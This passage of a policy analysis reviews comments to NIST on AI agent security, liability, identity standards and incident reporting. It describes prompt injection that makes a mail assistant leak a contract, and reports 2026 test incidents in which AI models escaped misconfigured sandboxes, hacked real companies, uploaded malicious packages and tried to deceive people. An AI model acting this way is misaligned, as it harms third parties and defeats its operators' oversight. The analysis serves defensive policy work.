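Setting outcomes this way depends on being able to measure them. TechNet itself calls evaluation one of the most underdeveloped areas of agent security, so at present a company could often claim to have achieved an outcome without anyone being able to check. Both associations cite aviation as their model, where regulators moved from uniform technical rules towards performance standards. But the comparison supports flexible rules better than voluntary ones, because aviation has a regulator that can ground an aircraft,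 while NIST has no similar power over an AI agent.

Other commenters want more specific advice. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary designs and guides that show how to build secure connections, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). They also asked for a "nutrition label" that gives standard facts about each product, with more detail for riskier ones. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) wants guidance to specify "constrained deployments by default" in high-risk settings. A small bank can follow that advice more easily than a general instruction to achieve a secure outcome.

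TechNet also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under official supervision. *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same proposal. NIST could help design the tests, but it doesn't regulate these products, so it couldn't offer the usual incentive of relief from certain rules during the trial. A banking or health regulator would have to grant that relief.

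### Whose identity design becomes the default

Commenters broadly agree that each agent needs its own identity, but several companies are promoting their own designs. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposes an Agent Name Service built on them. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, wants cryptographic proof of an agent's permissions. Ericsson would treat agents as "new insiders" whose every request needs checking. NIST's current digital identity guidelines are a starting point, but most commenters on this subject consider them incomplete for agents.

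TechNet warns against "pay to play" schemes, in which developers would need an expensive certificate or a particular company's token before other systems would trust their agents. Start-ups, open-source projects and public bodies might not be able to afford this. TechNet also wants protection against companies that sit between agents and websites and might block agents by default or charge to let them through.

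Hayum and colleagues are more accepting of gatekeepers. They propose that model developers and cloud companies sign statements about which model an agent uses and, where they can, the software around it. Someone who runs an openly available model at home can change any part of it, so nobody could vouch for that agent in the same way. Such agents might have trouble joining trusted networks, which Hayum and colleagues suggest could be an advantage.

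That might improve security on a network that handles payments, but it would also give the large cloud companies a good deal of power over smaller competitors. A signature identifies an agent's maker, so that others can judge the agent by the company's record, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe. A new company has no record, and a well-known company's agent can still follow a hidden instruction. NIST could reduce the risk of gatekeeping by requiring that any organisation be allowed to issue identities in a common format, and letting each website or bank decide which issuers to trust.

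### Who should be responsible

TechNet argues that each company should be responsible for the part of a transaction over which it has operational control. This principle is fair, and who it makes responsible depends on the product. If the purchasing firm could have switched off its assistant's access to a contracts folder, the firm would be responsible. If the vendor sold the assistant with fixed permissions, the vendor would be responsible. Many cases fall in between, such as when the firm could have restricted access but the vendor allowed it by default and mentioned the setting only deep in the manual.

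TechNet adds that many of the most serious weaknesses arise in the system around the model, such as exposed passwords and missing logs. It cites practitioners' experience but gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since a well-known flaw in OpenClaw, the popular open-source agent, let an attacker take over a user's computer without involving the model. The claim also suits TechNet's members that develop models, because it shifts attention to connections that their customers often set up.

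Banks would prefer their vendors to carry more responsibility. ICBA asks for clear accountability across the vendor ecosystem and records that let a bank investigate an incident. CCIA accepts that companies need documentation about the models they build on, but it doesn't want mandatory public disclosures to reveal a model's weaknesses to attackers. A vendor could avoid this by giving test results to customers in confidence. The "nutrition label" would similarly provide more detail where the risk is higher. Confidential test results help a large bank more than a small firm, which may not have anyone who can interpret them.

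### What small firms can afford

Expensive security standards could put small companies at a disadvantage. ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of the largest cloud companies. Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If certifying a product cost $50,000, for example, a vendor with a million customers would pay five cents per customer, while one with a thousand would pay $50.

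The Technology Policy Institute describes a second way a standard can keep competitors out. If NIST's guidance favours one design, companies that already use it gain an advantage and everyone else has to rebuild. Identity is the clearest example, but the same could happen with certification or a required enforcement layer. Making the standard voluntary may not help much, because customers, insurers and courts may come to expect companies to follow it anyway.

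The Institute doubts that large companies are now capturing the process. The comments came from many parts of the industry, including model developers, cloud platforms, and companies that sell identity, monitoring and isolation tools. The Institute thinks no part is concentrated enough for one company's preferences to define the whole framework.

This is fairly reassuring about the framework as a whole, but less so about its individual parts. A company can benefit from having its identity design adopted without having any influence over monitoring or isolation. Whether that happens depends far more on how many serious competitors it has in identity than on the variety of companies elsewhere in the industry. The Institute's concern about identity is therefore stronger than its general doubts about capture suggest. The Institute also says that only ACT raised competition directly, although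 TechNet made a similar point when it warned about "pay to play" schemes.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says that companies may hesitate to share information about attacks for fear of an antitrust case. In a 2014 policy statement, the US competition authorities said that sharing technical details of cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but their examples were things like malicious web addresses. The think tank wants the statement to cover patterns of prompt injection and signs of poisoned data too, and it wants a legal safe harbour for cooperation on AI safety and security.

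Updating the statement seems sensible, because attackers can reuse a successful message against many firms. A broad safe harbour is riskier, since companies that meet to discuss attacks could also agree on a standard that suits them. Limiting the protection to information about attacks and defences would reduce that risk.

### Testing the requests against interest

Nearly every company that commented has something to gain from its own recommendations, which affects how much weight their agreement deserves. The recommendations may still be right, because companies that sell a control often know it best. The table shows who would probably gain from each main request and who would pay for it.

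| Request | Who would probably gain | Who would bear the cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules outside the model | Security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Elastic | Companies that build and run agents |
| Verifiable identities for agents | Identity vendors such as Okta | Developers who have to adopt the chosen design |
| More monitoring and logging | Vendors of monitoring tools such as Splunk | Firms that run agents and store the logs |
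| Public research and tests on prompt injection | Model developers | Taxpayers |
| Standard information about AI products | Banks and other customers | AI vendors |
| Voluntary guidance | Companies that would otherwise have a binding duty | Customers and others harmed by an insecure product |

The case for fixed rules outside the model is the strongest. Security vendors would gain from such rules, but Perplexity also recommends them, even though it would have to pay for such a layer in its own products. Model developers have little commercial reason to admit that training can't yet stop prompt injection, so their admission is stronger evidence than a security vendor's warning. Still, the admission partly serves their interests, because it supports their request for public research and may make customers less likely to blame them after an attack. Commenters with nothing to sell reached the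 same view, and it fits the results of the attack tests.

The Technology Policy Institute slightly overstates one part of this agreement by listing the Frontier Model Forum among those who say that at least one fixed layer is necessary. The Forum's letter recommends combining fixed controls with defences that reason, and says that traditional controls can't deal with every risk from the model. The letter gives a larger role to the AI-based defences that the Forum's members develop.

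The request for voluntary guidance is the hardest to separate from self-interest, because most of the companies and associations that make it would have to follow any binding rules. Their filings also offer little evidence that companies adopt voluntary controls. TechNet describes deployments where agents have too much access and firms keep poor logs, even though NIST has offered voluntary advice on both for years. This shows that publishing good advice is not enough, though it doesn't prove that a mandate would work better.

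The number of commenters who agree is also a weak guide to independent support. TechNet, CCIA and the Frontier Model Forum all contrast "deterministic" controls with "reasoning-based" defences. TechNet and CCIA also make the same comparison with aviation and mention the same open-source testing tool and set of industry principles. The three groups' memberships overlap, so their filings probably represent fewer than three independent opinions.

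### Commenters outside industry

Think tanks and researchers agree with industry on many engineering questions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University also wants NIST to extend its existing frameworks, according to the Technology Policy Institute. CSET notes that adaptive attacks have succeeded against published defences and that standards for logging are underdeveloped. Hayum and colleagues stress that an agent's risk depends on how it is deployed as well as on its model.

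The main difference is that some of these commenters want binding duties. Mallah argues that a company's assessment of its own product is not enough, because the company has a commercial interest in releasing the product. He wants assessors without that interest, and a mandatory list of each agent's components, their origins and their known weaknesses. He also thinks companies would adopt security controls faster if authorities clarified who is liable under existing law when an agent causes harm.

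Mallah also wants automatic monitors that can shut down a high-risk agent without waiting for a person. This makes sense for an agent that can empty an account in seconds. But false alarms are a problem here too, because a monitor that watches millions of harmless actions could keep stopping an agent that a hospital or utility relies on. It would be safer to suspend just the suspicious action where possible, and shut down the agent only when waiting could do serious damage.

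Siskind and colleagues would add binding requirements to federal purchasing. Vendors would have to meet updated NIST standards and supply a list of their AI's components. Agencies would test agents before first use and again after major changes. Siskind and colleagues recommend the principle of "least agency", which limits how much an agent may decide for itself as well as what it may access. For example, an agent could have permission to pay invoices, but only those a person has selected.

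Siskind and colleagues propose a design method that starts from the worst outcomes. An agency would list what must never happen, trace how an agent could cause it and remove those paths. For the purchasing firm, the list might begin with the supplier contract leaving the company. This method avoids having to predict every attack, but it can't prevent a harm that nobody thought to list, so they also recommend monitoring and human oversight. They cite a security company's finding of 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in a marketplace for OpenClaw, or roughly one in 13. At that rate, an agency that let employees install any add-on would probably soon have a malicious one on its systems.

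The CNAS filing is closer to industry's position, as most of its recommendations are for research and voluntary standards. But it challenges some AI companies' practice of attracting business customers by promising to keep no record of their inputs or outputs. Hayum and colleagues suggest voluntary guidelines under which companies would keep limited data about agents' behaviour for perhaps 30 days, so that investigators could study an attack. The data would exclude the content of messages where possible. Customers who chose the product for its privacy may object even to this, and attackers could steal the stored records.

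In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), researchers draw on their own studies of agents and ask how reliable an agent has to be before anyone depends on it. The Technology Policy Institute reports that they want reliability of 99.9% to 99.999% in critical infrastructure. For an agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day, that range runs from one failure a day to one every 100 days. Most of the industry requests concern attacks, but a hospital would also need to know how often the agent fails when nobody is attacking it.

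These commenters have interests too. Think tanks depend on donors and on attention for their ideas, and they would not have to pay for the controls they recommend. Their support is still useful evidence about the engineering merits of those controls, because they don't sell them. Their disagreement with companies over whether duties should be binding is mostly about who should pay for security, which better attack tests alone won't settle.

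### Which requests governments have met

The government has published the summary by Riggs and colleagues and has acted on some of the requests. The table compares the main requests with what has happened since.

| Request | Who asked | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Keep guidance voluntary | Trade associations and banks | Met so far: NIST's work on agents remains voluntary |
| Extend existing frameworks | Most groups | Under way, but NIST still listed its control overlays for agents as planned work in late October |
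| Put the agent overlays first and publish interim guidance | Siskind and colleagues | Not met by late October, when the only draft text was for predictive AI |
| Common standards for agent identity | Identity vendors, TechNet and CNAS | Partly met: NIST has published design principles, but was still planning its demonstration in November |
| Better definitions of incidents involving agents | Anthropic and Microsoft | Partly met: NIST, the NSA and CISA published incident practices in October, and NIST's general guide is due for revision |
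| Security requirements in federal purchasing | TechNet, CCIA and the two think tanks that want binding duties | Partly met for national security systems; the 2025 rule on buying language models concerns what they say |

The government has fully met the request that required the least action, but has taken longer on requests for technical work. The delay matters most to the firms that asked for practical examples, because large vendors can design their own controls while they wait.

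Industry asked for flexible guidance to speed up adoption, but the allied cyber agencies' May guidance advises a slower approach than most companies wanted. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks.

Banks asked NIST for designs they could follow and facts about the products they buy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on AI in November, but it is meant to help the agency's own examiners judge how banks use AI.

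## How voluntary guidance comes to bind, and who must report incidents

No company has to follow NIST's advice on agents, but customers, courts, insurers and state legislatures can make it expensive to ignore. The Technology Policy Institute expects NIST's standards to become the benchmark for reasonable care in lawsuits and to appear in federal contracts and insurers' criteria. NIST's older security guidance is already used in some of these ways. For guidance on agents, this is still mostly a forecast, partly because NIST hasn't drafted the controls that a contract or a court would cite.

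### Federal contracts and cloud services

SP 800-53, NIST's control catalogue, is voluntary for private companies, but federal agencies must use it under standards that the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes binding. Cloud vendors that want federal customers usually go through FedRAMP, which assesses a service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. FedRAMP's traditional requirements also come from SP 800-53. A vendor selling a mail assistant to agencies may therefore have to show how it meets AC-6, the least-privilege control, although no law regulates mail assistants.

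Voluntary NIST guidance has already created legal liability for defence contractors. SP 800-171, NIST's guide to protecting sensitive government data on contractors' computers, became binding when the Pentagon wrote it into its contracts. One contractor, MORSECORP, reported a compliance score of 104 out of 110, but a consultant later put the score at −142. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the Justice Department's claims, including that it had delayed correcting the score.

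This can't yet happen with NIST's controls for agents, because the overlays don't exist. An agency can already write its own contract terms, such as barring an assistant from sending mail outside the agency without approval. Once NIST publishes an overlay for single agents, an agency could adopt it with one sentence in a contract. Private customers might benefit too, since a vendor that has built tighter permissions for the government has little reason to withhold them from others.

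### Courts and insurers

If the supplier sued the purchasing firm for negligence over the leaked contract, it would have to show that the firm owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and so caused it a loss. NIST guidance matters mainly for deciding what counts as reasonable care. The supplier could argue that an assistant summarising mail had no need to open the contracts folder. The firm could reply that reading contracts was one of the employee's "assigned tasks" under AC-6. That reply would be much weaker if an overlay defined the task as the employee's latest request.

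A court doesn't have to accept NIST's advice or common practice as the measure of reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, though tugboats didn't generally carry them. A firm that gives its AI assistant access to everything because other firms do the same could be held liable on similar reasoning.

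Guidance can also protect the defendant. An Ohio law of 2018 gives a company a defence against lawsuits over leaks of personal data if it reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53. The defence would not cover a leak of the supplier contract if the contract contained no personal data. The supplier may not need a negligence claim, because a confidentiality clause in the contract would probably be easier to enforce.

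The Technology Policy Institute made its prediction about negligence in June 2026. Negligence cases often take years, so a court probably won't have to decide soon how much weight to give NIST's work on agents.

Insurers can act sooner because they set their own terms. They ask applicants about their security, and a company that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, saying that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides then agreed to cancel it. An insurer could also ask whether a firm's AI assistant can send files to strangers, and NIST's overlays would give it standard questions. The Institute expects insurers to do this but gives no examples of any that have done so for agents.

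### State laws that refer to guidance

Legislators can also cite a voluntary document in a law, as Texas did with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the framework's generative AI profile or a similar recognised framework. But the law mainly prohibits uses such as intentional discrimination and encouraging self-harm, so the defence has little to do with limiting what an AI mail assistant can open.

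California's SB 53 lets the state's emergency services office, which receives reports of AI incidents, designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal document must be at least roughly as strict as those rules. A developer can then choose to follow it instead, but if it makes that choice and doesn't comply, it breaks state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable under California law.

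### What the frontier laws require, and of whom

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use national and international standards. It also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

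New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

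These laws do not cover a company that only connects someone else's model to its own data. California's applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A vendor that builds an assistant around a rented model is not covered either, because it has not trained one. A bank could connect such a model to millions of accounts without becoming a frontier developer. Adjusting the model with the bank's own documents would not normally change this, because it would use only a tiny fraction of the required computing power.

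The laws may still help deployers a little, because a published framework or an audit can reveal that a model's developer is careless. But these documents mostly concern catastrophic risks, so they don't have to include what deployers most need to know, such as how often the model follows instructions hidden in an email.

### Tests that reached real companies

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Such tests measure how well a model can attack computers by asking it to break into imitation targets. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where people outside the test could have downloaded it.

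The faulty connection made the break-ins possible, but Anthropic also attributed them partly to the models' behavior. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. A working network block would have kept the models off the internet whether or not they treated their surroundings as real.

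Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and NPR also mentioned an error in the sandbox that should have contained the test. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. This is a guess about what the companies' monitoring missed, but it is worrying because these researchers know how the tests work.

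In a separate UK AI Security Institute case, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stresses the deception. A misconfigured connection can explain how a model reaches a real person, but not why it then lies to them.

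California's law probably did not require reports of most of these incidents. It requires reports of theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is physically hurt. It also requires reports of harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in at one company, with no injuries and no deception of the developer, seems to meet none of these tests. The public may know about the Anthropic incidents only because the company chose to disclose them.

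### The October 2026 practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA responded in mid-October with ten voluntary practices. These are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they "may also apply to deployers".

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
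| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity |
| Recover | 7. Strengthening containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

Much of the first practice addresses the summer's failures. NIST, NSA and CISA advise testers to restrict an agent's network access, if possible to a list of approved addresses, and to send all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. Testers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They should use each test environment only once if possible, so that one agent can't leave notes or files there for another. The agencies still want testers to tell the agent what is out of bounds, but an agent that ignored these instructions would also face a technical barrier.

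In the practices, the agencies also caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that frontier companies do almost exactly this, because there is too much data for people to read. This advice will therefore be expensive to follow. A company could have people check a sample of the activity and investigate alarms, though the sample could easily miss a brief escape.

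Two other recommendations are that executives should learn the risks before they approve pausing or restarting a project, and that companies should work with independent outside auditors. Johnson quotes critics who say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and who ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience of break-ins but probably less of testing how a model behaves, and a serious incident may well require both kinds of experience.

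The practices apply least privilege to agents, so a deployer could use some of them too. In a press release, NSA (2026) "strongly" encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, a much wider audience than the document was written for. A small firm would have little use for advice on stopping an agent from copying its model's weights, but it could limit its assistant's network access and practise shutting it down.

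### A hijacked agent is not a control incident

The practices introduce the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set on the task or undermine human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. According to a footnote, actions resulting from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they can't be the main cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident.

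The attack on the purchasing assistant falls outside the definition because the stranger told the assistant to send the contract. The NSA's press release could mislead a firm about this. It describes control incidents as significant actions "outside of the user's intent" and gives moving sensitive data to an unauthorised system as an example. The leak would fit that description, since the employee had asked only for a summary.

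The exclusion is reasonable because investigators look for an attacker and a hostile message after a hijacking, but need to find out why the agent exceeded its task after an uninstructed action. However, they may not know which kind of incident they face until they have finished investigating. If an agent emails a contract to a stranger, the logs look much the same in either case, especially if nobody recorded what the model had read. A firm would do better to use the same first steps for both and classify the incident later.

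The leak would normally count as a cybersecurity incident under the older federal definition, which appears in FISMA and NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61. The first half of that definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and it applies here because the stranger had no authority to see the contract. The second half covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies.

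The older definition works less well when there is no attack and an agent causes harm through access it was allowed to use. Anthropic and Microsoft both raised this problem in their comments to NIST. The table applies the two definitions to four cases.

| What happens | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's hidden text makes the assistant send out a contract | Yes | No, because an attacker directed it |
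| A model under test breaks into a real company | Yes | Yes, if the operator meant it to stay in the test |
| An assistant asked only to summarise mail pays an invoice | Unclear, unless the payment broke a policy | Yes, if the payment is significant |
| An assistant told to "deal with my mail" sends a contract to the wrong supplier by mistake | Arguable | Doubtful, because the task was so broad |

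The last case may meet neither definition, even though the firm has lost a confidential document. A written rule that assistants may never send contracts outside the company would help, because breaking it would be a policy violation under the older definition and breach a limit under the new one. Many firms have such rules for employees but haven't extended them to software that acts for employees.

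NIST is working on updates to the older guidance. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, uses a working definition in which the AI is the victim or target. This would still leave out incidents in which an agent causes the damage. In NIST's (2026) programme for the same May workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argues that every phase of incident response needs rethinking when an autonomous agent is involved. In the recovery phase, for example, restoring a server from a backup removes malware but not an agent's tendency to exceed its task.

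### What affected third parties get

Some critics think the October practices neglect the companies that agents break into. The December opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the practices leave these victims dangerously exposed.

Practice 8 calls for coordination with affected parties, and practice 2 includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents and send information. This channel could be important because a company that finds an intruder on its network may be the first to notice that a test has gone wrong. Testers who believe an agent is still inside its sandbox won't know to stop it.

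Parnes's criticism is stronger on whom the document addresses. Its advice is for the organisation that runs the agent, so a victim depends on that organisation's willingness to follow it. Because the practices are voluntary, they give the victim no right to the logs, which may be the best record of what the agent copied or changed. Victims also need advice of their own. SANS, a security training organisation, asks companies whether their incident plans cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. A company that had never considered this might spend days treating the intrusion as an ordinary criminal attack.

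More than 400 people attended the May workshop. NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. It would be useful to add an agreed minimum of evidence that a developer should give the victim of an incident. Developers may resist because their logs can reveal how a model works, but they could share only the parts that concern the victim's own systems.

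### Who must report what

Several US rules require reports of incidents, but none of them applies to agents in general.

| Rule | Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
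| Federal law on critical infrastructure (CIRCIA), once its rule takes effect | Covered organisations in 16 critical sectors | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours |
| Federal securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Material cybersecurity incidents | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
| State data breach laws | Most companies that hold personal data | Leaks of certain personal data | Varies |
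| October 2026 practices | Nobody | Control incidents | Voluntary |

CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, could cover the most organisations that run agents. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, the proposed rule would cover many software developers and IT service providers that support critical sectors, but generally not advertising agencies, law firms or think tanks. Exterro's *Data Privacy Alerts* reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target first to May 2026 and then to September.

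CIRCIA requires reports of serious effects, whatever technology caused them. If a hijacked agent shut down a water utility's billing and control systems, the utility would probably have to report it. If the agent only read a few confidential files, that might not count as a substantial incident, even though every utility using the same product could have the same weakness. In that case, CISA would learn of the weakness only after it had caused serious damage somewhere.

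The purchasing firm may not have to report its leak to any authority, because it isn't a frontier developer, a listed company or part of a critical sector, and the contract contained no personal data. The confidentiality clause may require the firm to tell its supplier, but the supplier has no way to warn the vendor's other customers, who may be open to the same attack.

### The information-sharing centre and the clearinghouse

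Voluntary sharing is supposed to fill this gap. The slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish it from formal reporting. Companies, researchers and governments share information continuously to learn and prevent harm, while a formal report notifies a designated authority of an incident that meets set criteria. For example, a firm could share the text of a failed attack. No reporting rule would require this, but it might help another firm prevent a successful attack.

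The US government has planned two bodies that could help, the Action Plan's AI information-sharing centre and the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. The centre was apparently not running in March 2026, eight months after the plan, when Siskind and colleagues asked CISA to launch it immediately. It is unclear whether the centre has opened since, or how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled, if any. The clearinghouse would be of limited use against prompt injection, which no patch fully fixes.

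CISA's role is uncertain too. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project. CISA already exchanges warnings with hospitals, utilities and local governments, many of which will run AI agents but never train a model. Without those contacts, a task force may find it easier to reach AI companies than their customers.

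In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields to rank possible improvements to AI security. The respondents ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. For cost-effectiveness, they ranked it sixth, and frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents third. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services and disclose that they could profit from the recommendations. This is a reason for caution about their proposals on audits and red-teaming, but less so about incident sharing, which would bring them less business.

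Until the government's centre is working, companies have to rely on smaller arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum runs one that lets its members, mostly large developers, warn one another about new attacks. A firm that uses a mail assistant depends on the warning reaching its vendor and on the vendor passing it on.
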